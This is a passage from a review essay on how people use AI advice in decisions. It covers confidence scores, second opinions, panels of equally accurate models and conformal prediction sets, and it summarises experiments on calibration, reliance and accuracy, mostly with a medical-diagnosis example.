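Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how often players' final choice was the colour that made up most of the pile. After a wrong first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those with misleading samples. After a right first guess, the better-aligned groups did 1 to 2 points worse. Better calibration can't explain the advantage, because the group with misleading samples had the smallest calibration error (0.036, compared with 0.055 for fair samples and 0.090 for exaggerated ones).

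The samples may explain much of the 15-point gap, though. Suppose a pile is 55% red and the AI's estimate is 40%. A player with a misleading sample probably sees mostly black cards, guesses black, and finds that the AI agrees. She has no reason to change her mind, however sensibly she weighs the estimate. The AI did disagree with players' first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups. The researchers also calculated how well the best monotone rule would have done in each group. The results hardly differed, so the limit in their theorem can't account for the gap.

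The fourth group is a fairer test, because its players saw the same kind of cards as the third group and only the AI's estimate changed. Realignment improved their final choices by about 2 points, both when their first guess was right and when it was wrong, although the evidence is weak for the cases where it was wrong. An improvement of this size may not justify asking every doctor to enter an opinion before seeing a score.

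### Does alignment make a score easier to learn?

Alignment might matter more to someone who uses the same classifier for years. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study this mathematically in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. They measure regret, the total value a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Let |H| be the number of confidence levels the person distinguishes and |B| the number of possible scores. Without alignment, every learner faces some situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of possible scores.

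A doctor who has four levels of concern and sees a score from 1 to 100 could face 400 combinations of the two. With alignment, she has to find only four score thresholds, one for each level of concern, whereas without it she can't reliably apply what she learns about one combination to another.

The researchers tested this by running learning programs on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Programs that assumed alignment lost less than one that learned about every combination separately, even where alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the chance of a high income didn't rise steadily with the score. The tests show how much a learner could gain from alignment, but they don't show that people learn this way. The theory also assumes that the learner always finds out the outcome.

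### Learning to correct a miscalibrated score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct a misleading score through practice. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

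The researchers varied the AI's stated confidence, but it was right half the time in every condition. The best strategy was to accept the standard version's answers when its confidence was above 50%, the overconfident version's above 75%, and the underconfident version's above 25%. In a fourth version, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
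|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds, but 19% in the last ten.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. General trust in the AI is represented by b, and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in the AI's confidence. At the start, b was about 0.6, so people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9, and people took the same 50% to mean only a 13% chance. With the underconfident AI, b rose to 2.5, and they took 50% to mean a 92% chance.

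Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The doctor in the first table would probably have an even harder time. For her high-concern patients, a rise in the score from 40% to 50% means a lower risk, so she would have to learn a reversal that applies to only some patients and only part of the scale.

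The experiment made learning easy in other ways. Feedback was immediate, and participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the score. The AI's confidence also separated its right and wrong answers so well that a perfect judge would have reached 97% accuracy. A hospital could recreate some of these conditions by letting staff practise on past cases with known outcomes, but it can't assume that doctors will learn to correct for a bad score just by using it at work.

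### When a confident AI is wrong

A score that is informative on average can still mislead in a single case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's answers. In the study, 272 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $80,000, using details such as education, job type and weekly hours. After 10 practice cases, each person judged 40 cases, of which the AI got 32 right. Participants received feedback after every decision.

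| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after being told it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The last version was meant to convey the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to group people by where the AI tended to make mistakes. Participants saw only a figure such as "82.5%" for people similar to the one they were judging, without the tree or an explanation of the AI's weaknesses.

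Only the two groups shown information about the individual case did significantly better than the group without AI. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so that comparison isn't fully randomized. The confidence group also scored higher than the AI's 80%, but the paper includes no test of whether that difference could be due to chance.

For four of the AI's eight errors, its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both low, as they should be to warn people. For the other four, both figures were misleadingly high. The researchers compared how often people followed the AI's answer when they saw such figures with how often they followed it when they saw the answer alone.

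| | Odds of following, with confidence | Odds of following, with accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| AI was wrong and the figure was low | 0.6 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| AI was wrong and the figure was high | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

If a person would follow 80% of the confidently wrong answers without a score (odds of 4 to 1), multiplying those odds by 2.8 would raise the share to about 92%. Case-level confidence therefore helped with low-confidence errors but made over-reliance worse on high-confidence ones. It helped overall because only a tenth of the cases were confident errors. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy on similar people supports slightly better judgement than showing confidence, but the two did not differ significantly on either kind of error.

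### The same format can help in one task and not in another

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with other kinds of support in two tasks. One used visual puzzles in which people pick the missing panel of a pattern, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each person answered ten questions, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was right about six.

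On the puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with AI support, depending on its form. Accuracy was highest with probabilities, but the forms of support didn't differ significantly from one another. On the logic questions, probabilities didn't improve accuracy, but explanations written by a language model improved it greatly.

| Shown with the AI's answer to logic questions | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
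|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers. A probability can make someone doubt an answer without helping them find a better one. Explanations helped on the logic problems, perhaps because they set out steps that a reader can check. But on the visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any format. Each group had only 20 people and the difference between formats could be due to chance, so the ranking needs replication.

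The puzzle results also suggest that people didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. They applied this rule to the same responses after the experiment, so it may do less well on new ones.

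### Numbers, words and categories

Even a well-calibrated number helps only if people understand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about chatbots that display their confidence. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview. Most preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because they seemed more exact, though some found a percentage vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated it.

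The same researchers then showed 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a confidence of 85% or 30%, sources alone, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how people rated the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured ratings, not decisions, so it can't show which format leads to better decisions.

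Another problem with words is that people attach different probabilities to the same word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models rate such expressions as more probable than people typically do, with the largest gap for "possible". A reader may therefore take a model's "possible" to mean a lower probability than the model assigns to it. Categories such as "high confidence" are similarly vague unless the developer publishes the probability range for each one.

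These are reasons to prefer numbers only if the numbers are sound. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it rated its confidence on a numerical scale whose top value, 5, meant certain. A language model's rating of its own confidence differs from a classifier's score that a hospital has checked against outcomes, although both may appear on a screen as a number.

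Showing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical of the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who used a language model without uncertainty information rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.28 out of 5 and in the AI's at 3.24. When the display showed uncertainty about individual relations in the AI's reasoning, confidence in their own answers fell to 4.09 and confidence in the AI's rose to 3.52.

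## Does it help to show several scores or several models' answers?

A confidence score doesn't show which other answers came close or whether another model would have given the same answer. Designers can display either of these, or scores for other outcomes. All of these displays can be called "several scores", but the numbers mean different things in each.

| What the screen shows | Example for Anna | How the numbers relate |
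|---|---|---|
| One model's scores for every category | Benign 30%, with the other 70% divided among four types of cancer | They add up to 100% |
| Scores for different outcomes | Cancer 70%, serious complication of surgery 40% | They answer separate questions and needn't add up to anything |
| Several models' answers to one question | Cancer 70% from one model, 40% from another | They are rival estimates of the same thing |

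Without clear labels, a gynaecologist who saw "70%" and "40%" couldn't tell whether two models had given different probabilities of cancer or one program had given a warning about the operation.

### One model's scores for every category

The most direct test of this display comes from skin cancer. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them certified dermatologists, to diagnose photographs of pigmented skin lesions. There were seven possible diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. Each batch had 28 photographs, four of each diagnosis. People diagnosed every photograph without help and then again with one of four kinds of support:

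- a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the same network's single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar photographs with known diagnoses, which the network had retrieved
- the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Showing people the network's seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 11.5 to 15.2 points). Showing the earlier raters' choices also helped, but showing the single malignancy probability or the similar photographs did not. People got a second look at the photograph with every kind of support, so the second look can't explain the gain.

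The result doesn't show that seven numbers are always better than one, because people had to name the diagnosis, and a probability of malignancy can't separate a melanoma from another skin cancer. Tschandl and colleagues accept that the single number may suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar photographs, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and they opened fewer of the photographs as time went on.

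The lower scores did seem to affect people's decisions. People who changed their diagnosis almost always switched to the network's top choice, especially when it scored far above their own. Those who rejected the top choice had usually picked the network's second or third choice. A doctor who sees that her diagnosis scored close to the top choice may have a reason to keep it, which she wouldn't have if she saw only the top answer.

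Beginners changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and experts in 14.7%. Experts who were unsure of their first diagnosis gained 13.4 points from the network, while confident experts gained nothing. The researchers judged confidence by how quickly people answered, which is only a rough guide.

A doctor using the network was 77.0% accurate, about the same as the network alone, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses on the full test set. That average is the fair benchmark because every diagnosis was equally common in the batches. Combining many people's judgements with the network's probabilities did better than either alone, with 81.0% accuracy compared with 76.9% for the network and 73.7% for the pooled judgements.

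People who saw all seven scores, including experts, were still misled when the scores were wrong. In a follow-up with 155 people, the researchers rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The altered output produced a median loss of 6.3 points, whereas the genuine output had produced a median gain of 9.5.

The researchers also ran a small test of treatment decisions. Eleven doctors reviewed cases they had managed in person, without knowing the patients were their own. After seeing the probabilities, they switched from removing a lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions.

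Later work supports the general benefit of AI help in this task. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) reports that accuracy rose with AI support from 57% to 77% for benign growths of the skin's outer layer and from 51% to 67% for an early form of skin cancer and its precursors. The published version describes 41 readers who used the same web platform and pool of images as Tschandl's study, so this is not a fully independent replication. The study compared AI support with no support, so it can't show whether seven scores are better than one.

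Comparing results across studies doesn't answer the question either. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, lists what each study displayed. One study of remote consultations in Chile, for example, showed the top three diagnoses. But that study also used a different model and different patients from Tschandl's, so nobody could attribute a difference in results to the display.

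### Scores for different outcomes

A score for a second outcome often changes the threshold for acting on the first. With the harms that Wynants and colleagues assigned to ovarian surgery, operating has a lower expected harm than leaving the mass alone once the probability of cancer, p, passes about 6%. Suppose another model predicts that surgery is unusually dangerous for Anna, and that this adds 10 to the harm of operating whether or not she has cancer. The expected harm is then 25p + 15(1 − p) for operating and 95p for leaving the mass alone, so the threshold rises to 15/85, or about 18%.

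A woman with a 10% chance of cancer should therefore have the operation if her surgical risk is ordinary, but not if it is this high. A combined "risk score" would not help here, because a higher risk of cancer favours the operation and a higher surgical risk counts against it.

Scores for different outcomes can also look like independent evidence when they aren't. In the Public Safety Assessment, the scores for missing court and for a new crime may both be high because of the same past convictions, so a judge who takes one score as confirmation of the other counts those convictions twice. The bail trials described earlier didn't vary the number of scores, so they don't show whether two scores led to better decisions than one would have.

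### What agreement between two models is worth

Two models that agree are more convincing than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions. If K advisers are each right with probability p, make their errors independently and all give the same answer, that answer is right with probability

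1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ).

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 81 of 82 cases, or 98.8%. If they share all their errors, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 90% of the time, the same as either model alone. The table shows cases in between, for 1,000 questions, with each model getting 100 wrong.

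| Mistakes the models share | Questions on which they agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 820 | 98.8% |
| 25 | 850 | 97.1% |
| 50 | 900 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

A doctor who sees two models agree can't tell which row applies, but the developer can find out by counting the mistakes the models shared on past cases. Models trained on the same data are likely to share many mistakes, as Lockfisch and colleagues' chest X-ray models did.

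When two models are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, seeing both models' answers helps someone only if she gets more than half of the questions they disagree on right. Suppose each model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each is right on half of their disagreements, so she gets 900 right if she always follows the first model. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree on 180 questions and are both right on 810. If she gets 75% of the disputed questions right and accepts the shared answer on the rest, she gets 810 + 135 = 945 right. If the models instead share 50 mistakes, they disagree on only 100 questions, and she gets 850 + 75 = 925 right.

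In the survey reported in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), people who learned that equally good models can disagree about a case preferred to leave such cases to a human expert. But experts may also find these cases hard, and an expert who does no better than chance on them doesn't improve accuracy.

Adding models to a panel makes its majority more reliable but also makes some disagreement more likely. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. A user who distrusts a panel whenever its members disagree would therefore often distrust a very reliable one.

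If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the formula also works for a divided panel, with K as the majority's lead instead of the number of advisers. A 3–2 vote is then no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, and a 4–1 vote is as strong as three advisers who all agree.

### When a second opinion always appears

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes three randomized experiments on how people respond to a second opinion. Online participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that classified 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups also saw another worker's judgement of each review. The researchers chose these workers based on how often they agreed with the model.

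The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. The accuracy of the second opinions is calculated from how often the workers agreed with the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

| How often the second opinion agreed with the model | Accuracy of the second opinion | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
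|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

All the changes were statistically significant, but people's overall accuracy did not change significantly in any group. The groups differed in both the quality of the second opinion and how often it conflicted with the model. The second opinion in the bottom row was worse than guessing, yet it reduced reliance on the model the most.

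The figures in the top row show why people did not make more correct decisions even though they followed fewer wrong answers. Over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points, but under-reliance rose by 6.1, and the model was right three-quarters of the time. The expected change in accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1, or about −1.6 points. If both effects stayed the same for other models, a second opinion like this would help only when the model was right less than about 66% of the time.

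Participants had trouble telling when a disagreement meant the AI was wrong. For a typical participant and review, the researchers' statistical model implies that a disagreement from the best group of workers lowered the chance of following the AI from about 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from about 79% to 55% when it was wrong. People were no more likely to follow the AI when the second opinion agreed with it than when there was no second opinion. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used how often the second opinion disagreed to judge the AI's general quality, instead of working out who was right about each review. Participants did spend longer on each review when the second opinion often disagreed.

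The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion matters. Participants saw the same workers' judgements, but the researchers told some participants that the judgements came from another AI. The stated source made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three of them. In two of the four, overall accuracy was significantly lower than with no second opinion.

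This shows how people react to the label, but not how useful a real second model would be. Such a model might share more of the first model's errors than a human reader does. If it did, people would see fewer disagreements to warn them when the first model was wrong.

### Second opinions on request

Always showing a second opinion did harm partly by making people doubt correct answers. Lu and colleagues therefore let the 336 participants in their third experiment choose when to see one. Participants could press a button to see the judgement of another worker, who came from a group that agreed with the model either often or rarely.

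The button for requesting opinions did not significantly change over-reliance, and both groups that had it relied less on the model when it was right than people without the button did (Cohen's d of 0.12 and 0.16). Only 34.0% of people offered frequently agreeing opinions and 38.8% of those offered frequently disagreeing ones ever asked for one.

The results were better among people who used the button. The researchers matched each of the 31 people who had asked for opinions that often agreed with the model to a similar person without the option. Those who asked followed 47% of the model's wrong answers, while their matches followed 61%, and their under-reliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 people who asked for opinions that often disagreed with the model, over-reliance fell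 but under-reliance rose.

This result is promising but fragile, because the experiment randomized who had the button but people chose whether to press it, and matching can't remove differences that the researchers didn't measure. People also weren't very good at choosing when to press it. In the group with frequently agreeing opinions, those who used the button pressed it for 50.6% of the reviews the model got wrong and 46.5% of those it got right.

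### Panels of equally accurate models

Lu and colleagues used human judgements as second opinions, but *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) showed people predictions from a Rashomon set, a group of equally accurate models. The models were decision trees that each got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. The tasks were to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants made their own prediction, then saw those of one, three or five trees, with short written explanations, and could change their minds.

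Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% with one model to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not change significantly. Five models were not significantly better than one in any task.

Counting the votes automatically might have improved accuracy more. If the trees' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, which would have made the gain smaller. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could also have missed a small benefit from showing five models.

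People relied heavily on whether the panel was unanimous. The table covers the groups that saw three models' answers and cases where a person's first answer conflicted with the majority.

| Task | Switched to the majority: vote 3–0 | Switched to the majority: vote 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: vote 3–0 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: vote 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
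| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People were right to follow a unanimous panel more often, because it was more likely to be correct. But in the income task, people who had the correct answer and faced three wrong models switched to the models' answer about four times out of five. When one model dissented, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to reject a correct majority.

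With five models, a 4–1 vote still improved people's accuracy in every task, but a 3–2 vote did not. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from a near-even split. People may also have had little to gain, since a 3–2 vote contains no more information than one model's answer if the models' errors are independent.

Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others said they treated it as a vote count. To test whether human-like models would increase this pressure, the researchers gave another 88 people panels of models with faces, names and a conversational tone. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly.

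### When agreement is misleading

People can also be persuaded by agreement that has no value as evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people AI advice on used-car prices. One system combined separate assessments of the photographs and the written specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

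People followed the advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed, whether or not the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. The researchers had expected revealing disagreement to have the larger effect. They suggest showing the separate assessments only when these conflict and explaining what a conflict means for the system's reliability, but they did not test this.

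The participants had reason to trust agreement, since in many systems it does make an answer more likely to be right, and they had little reason to expect an exception. The result suggests that developers should measure how well agreement predicts a correct answer before showing it to users.

It is also unclear when agreement persuades people. It persuaded them in the car-price experiment, but in the film-review experiment a second opinion that agreed with the AI gave the AI's answer no extra weight. This may be because the car-price experiment showed two parts of a single system, while the film-review experiment showed a model and a supposedly separate adviser.

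Experienced quiz players benefited much more from conflicting answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 players formed teams and picked AI partners from a pool of 16. For each question analysed here, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

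The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have reached only 77.6%, so this is a clear case of complementarity. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs had different weaknesses, which made this gain more likely.

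The confidence scores contributed little. One question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The AIs came from different developers, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When teams chose between conflicting answers by comparing confidence, they were right only about half the time, but they did this only about 11 times, so the result is weak evidence about confidence scores in general. Teams relied on their own knowledge far more often, and were then right about nine times out of ten.

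Agreement from one AI could make a team's mistake harder to correct. In 31 cases, a team's first answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI had the right one. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 2.0% of the other cases in which they were wrong and help was available. Among teams that had been confident in their first answer, the failure rate was 81%.

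However, these 31 cases include only those where the agreement was wrong. In 604 other cases, an AI confirmed a correct first answer, and teams abandoned only 0.5% of those answers. Teams were therefore usually right to trust an AI that agreed with them, even though this trust made some errors very hard to correct.

Gor and colleagues also write that teams abandoned more than 10% of their right answers when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Their detailed figures show 0% for cases where the AIs agreed, so the claim is unreliable.

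With practice, the teams became better at resolving disagreements between the two AIs. The share of these cases in which they picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They could repeatedly check the AIs' answers against the results, and they knew the subject well enough to judge an explanation. The film-review participants had 20 reviews and no comparable chance to learn which source to trust.

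## Does it help to give a short list of possible answers?

A single classifier can also give several answers by listing every category it can't rule out. With two categories this adds little, because the list contains either one label or both, and listing both amounts to abstaining. ADNEX has five categories, so a list could narrow the diagnosis for a patient like Anna without settling it.

A list of fixed length, such as three categories for every patient, would be too long in clear cases and might be too short in hard ones. Conformal prediction varies the length from case to case. Its lists, called prediction sets, contain the right answer with a frequency that the developer chooses, known as the coverage.

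### How conformal prediction builds a list

Suppose Anna's hospital wants 90% coverage. It has a trained classifier and the records of 99 earlier patients with known diagnoses. The developers did not use these records for training.

1. For each of the 99, take the score that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result measures how badly the classifier fits the case. If it gave the correct diagnosis 90%, the misfit is 0.10, and if it gave it 5%, the misfit is 0.95.
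2. Sort the 99 misfits from lowest to highest and find the 90th. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every category whose misfit would be at most 0.85, which means every category with a score of at least 15%.

Anna's invented scores are 40% for advanced cancer, 30% for a benign tumour, 18% for early-stage cancer, 8% for a borderline tumour and 4% for a cancer that has spread from elsewhere. Her list contains the first three. A woman with a score of 92% for a benign tumour gets a list containing only "benign".

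In general, let f(x)ᵧ be the score for category y in case x, n the number of held-out cases and α the share of lists that may miss the right answer. Then

s(x, y) = 1 − f(x)ᵧ

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

where C(x) is the list and q is the misfit in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, among the held-out cases. In the example this is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why this works. If Anna comes from the same population as the other 99 women, the misfit of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis passes the cut-off. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces longer lists.

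### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients and over the possible sets of 99 held-out cases, so one hospital's coverage may be higher or lower if its 99 cases are unusual. A hospital's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 held-out cases and about 1 point with 999, according to a formula in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

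The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the chance that Anna's own list contains the right diagnosis may be higher or lower. Three-item lists, for example, might contain the right diagnosis less often than one-item lists. No method can guarantee a 90% chance for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arose. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless call the method "personalized".

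Coverage can be poor for some groups for the same reason. Suppose the lists contain the right answer for 855 of 900 women with common tumours (95%) and for 45 of 100 women with unusual ones (45%). Overall coverage is still the promised 90%, or 900 out of 1,000. A developer can calculate a separate cut-off for each group that she can identify in advance, but this takes more data. With a 90% target and only eight held-out cases in a group, the formula sets the cut-off at the ninth-lowest misfit. There are only eight, so the list has to include every possible answer.

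Finally, the new cases must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that all the cases together were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner or a change in who gets referred can break this condition, and then the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

### Lists of varying length against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a list helps people who can still choose an answer that isn't on it. Each of the 450 online participants did one of three tasks: naming the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three categories and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the coverage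 of the two kinds of list. All participants learned the correct answer after each response.

The effects on accuracy are Cohen's d, as in the experiments on second opinions.

| Task | Average length of conformal lists | Lists of three vs no list | Conformal lists vs no list | Conformal lists vs lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
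| Names | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% of the time with lists of three.

The lists didn't reliably save time. People with conformal lists were much faster than both other groups on the name task (d = 0.9), but response times didn't differ significantly on the other two tasks. On the emotion task, people without a list were fastest on average.

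Cresswell and colleagues credit the better accuracy to the shorter lists and to the information about uncertainty that a list's length gives. I suspect that much of the improvement came simply from revealing the classifier's top choice. The screens didn't mark that choice, so people given three options couldn't identify it, but people given a conformal list with one item could. Conformal lists helped most in those one-item cases. No group saw just the classifier's top answer, so the experiment can't show that a list is better than a single answer.

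People with conformal lists did worse than the classifier alone on emotions and names. On emotions, the classifier's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so they would have gained about 8 points by copying it. They did better than the classifier on objects, but so did people without any help.

The researchers recruited another 150 people for follow-up tests. When they lengthened the lists for the emotion task from an average of 2.5 categories to 2.8, accuracy was 56.9%, a drop of 2.2 points that is small enough to be due to chance. For lists of the same length, people did about equally well in both versions, but the version with longer lists had fewer one-item lists. On the object task, a weaker classifier reduced the advantage of conformal lists over lists of three.

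People seem to have taken the stated coverage seriously. The screen for the emotion task showed a 92% probability that the answer was on the list, and participants chose from the list 92% of the time. The match was almost as close on the other tasks. This doesn't show that participants went outside the list when the correct answer was missing from it. The wording also encouraged them to treat an average across comments as the probability for the comment in front of them.

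### Familiar and corrupted photographs

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison with a single answer. About 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 labels. Four were ordinary photographs like those in the classifier's training data. The researchers had corrupted the other 12, for example with severe blur, snow or frost. One group had no AI help. The others saw either the classifier's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal list without scores.

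Overall accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal lists. Results differed greatly between kinds of photograph. "Easy" and "hard" describe how well the classifier did, not how hard people found the picture.

| Photographs | Average length of conformal lists | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter lists | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
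| Corrupted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer lists | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs the classifier's first answer was right, so listing alternatives only gave people a chance to pick a wrong one. The conformal lists may also have been harder to use because they showed no scores. On familiar but hard photographs, accuracy with conformal lists fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the lists averaged about 51 labels instead of 8.

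Conformal lists did best on the hard corrupted photographs. In the bottom row, however, they led only because the top answer and the top ten made people less accurate. People were right about 52.2% of those pictures without AI, and a list of 91 labels did not improve their accuracy. The shorter lists were more useful, raising accuracy from 23.6% without AI to 45.1%.

In both rows of hard corrupted photographs, nine out of ten conformal lists contained the right label, but people overlooked it about half the time. The guarantee didn't apply to these photographs, because the held-out photographs were not corrupted. Coverage stayed high partly because the lists grew much longer and partly because of which photographs the researchers selected. In other selections, coverage was typically about 80%, below the 95% target. The experiment did not test changes in the data that make a classifier confidently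 wrong, which could produce short lists without the right answer.

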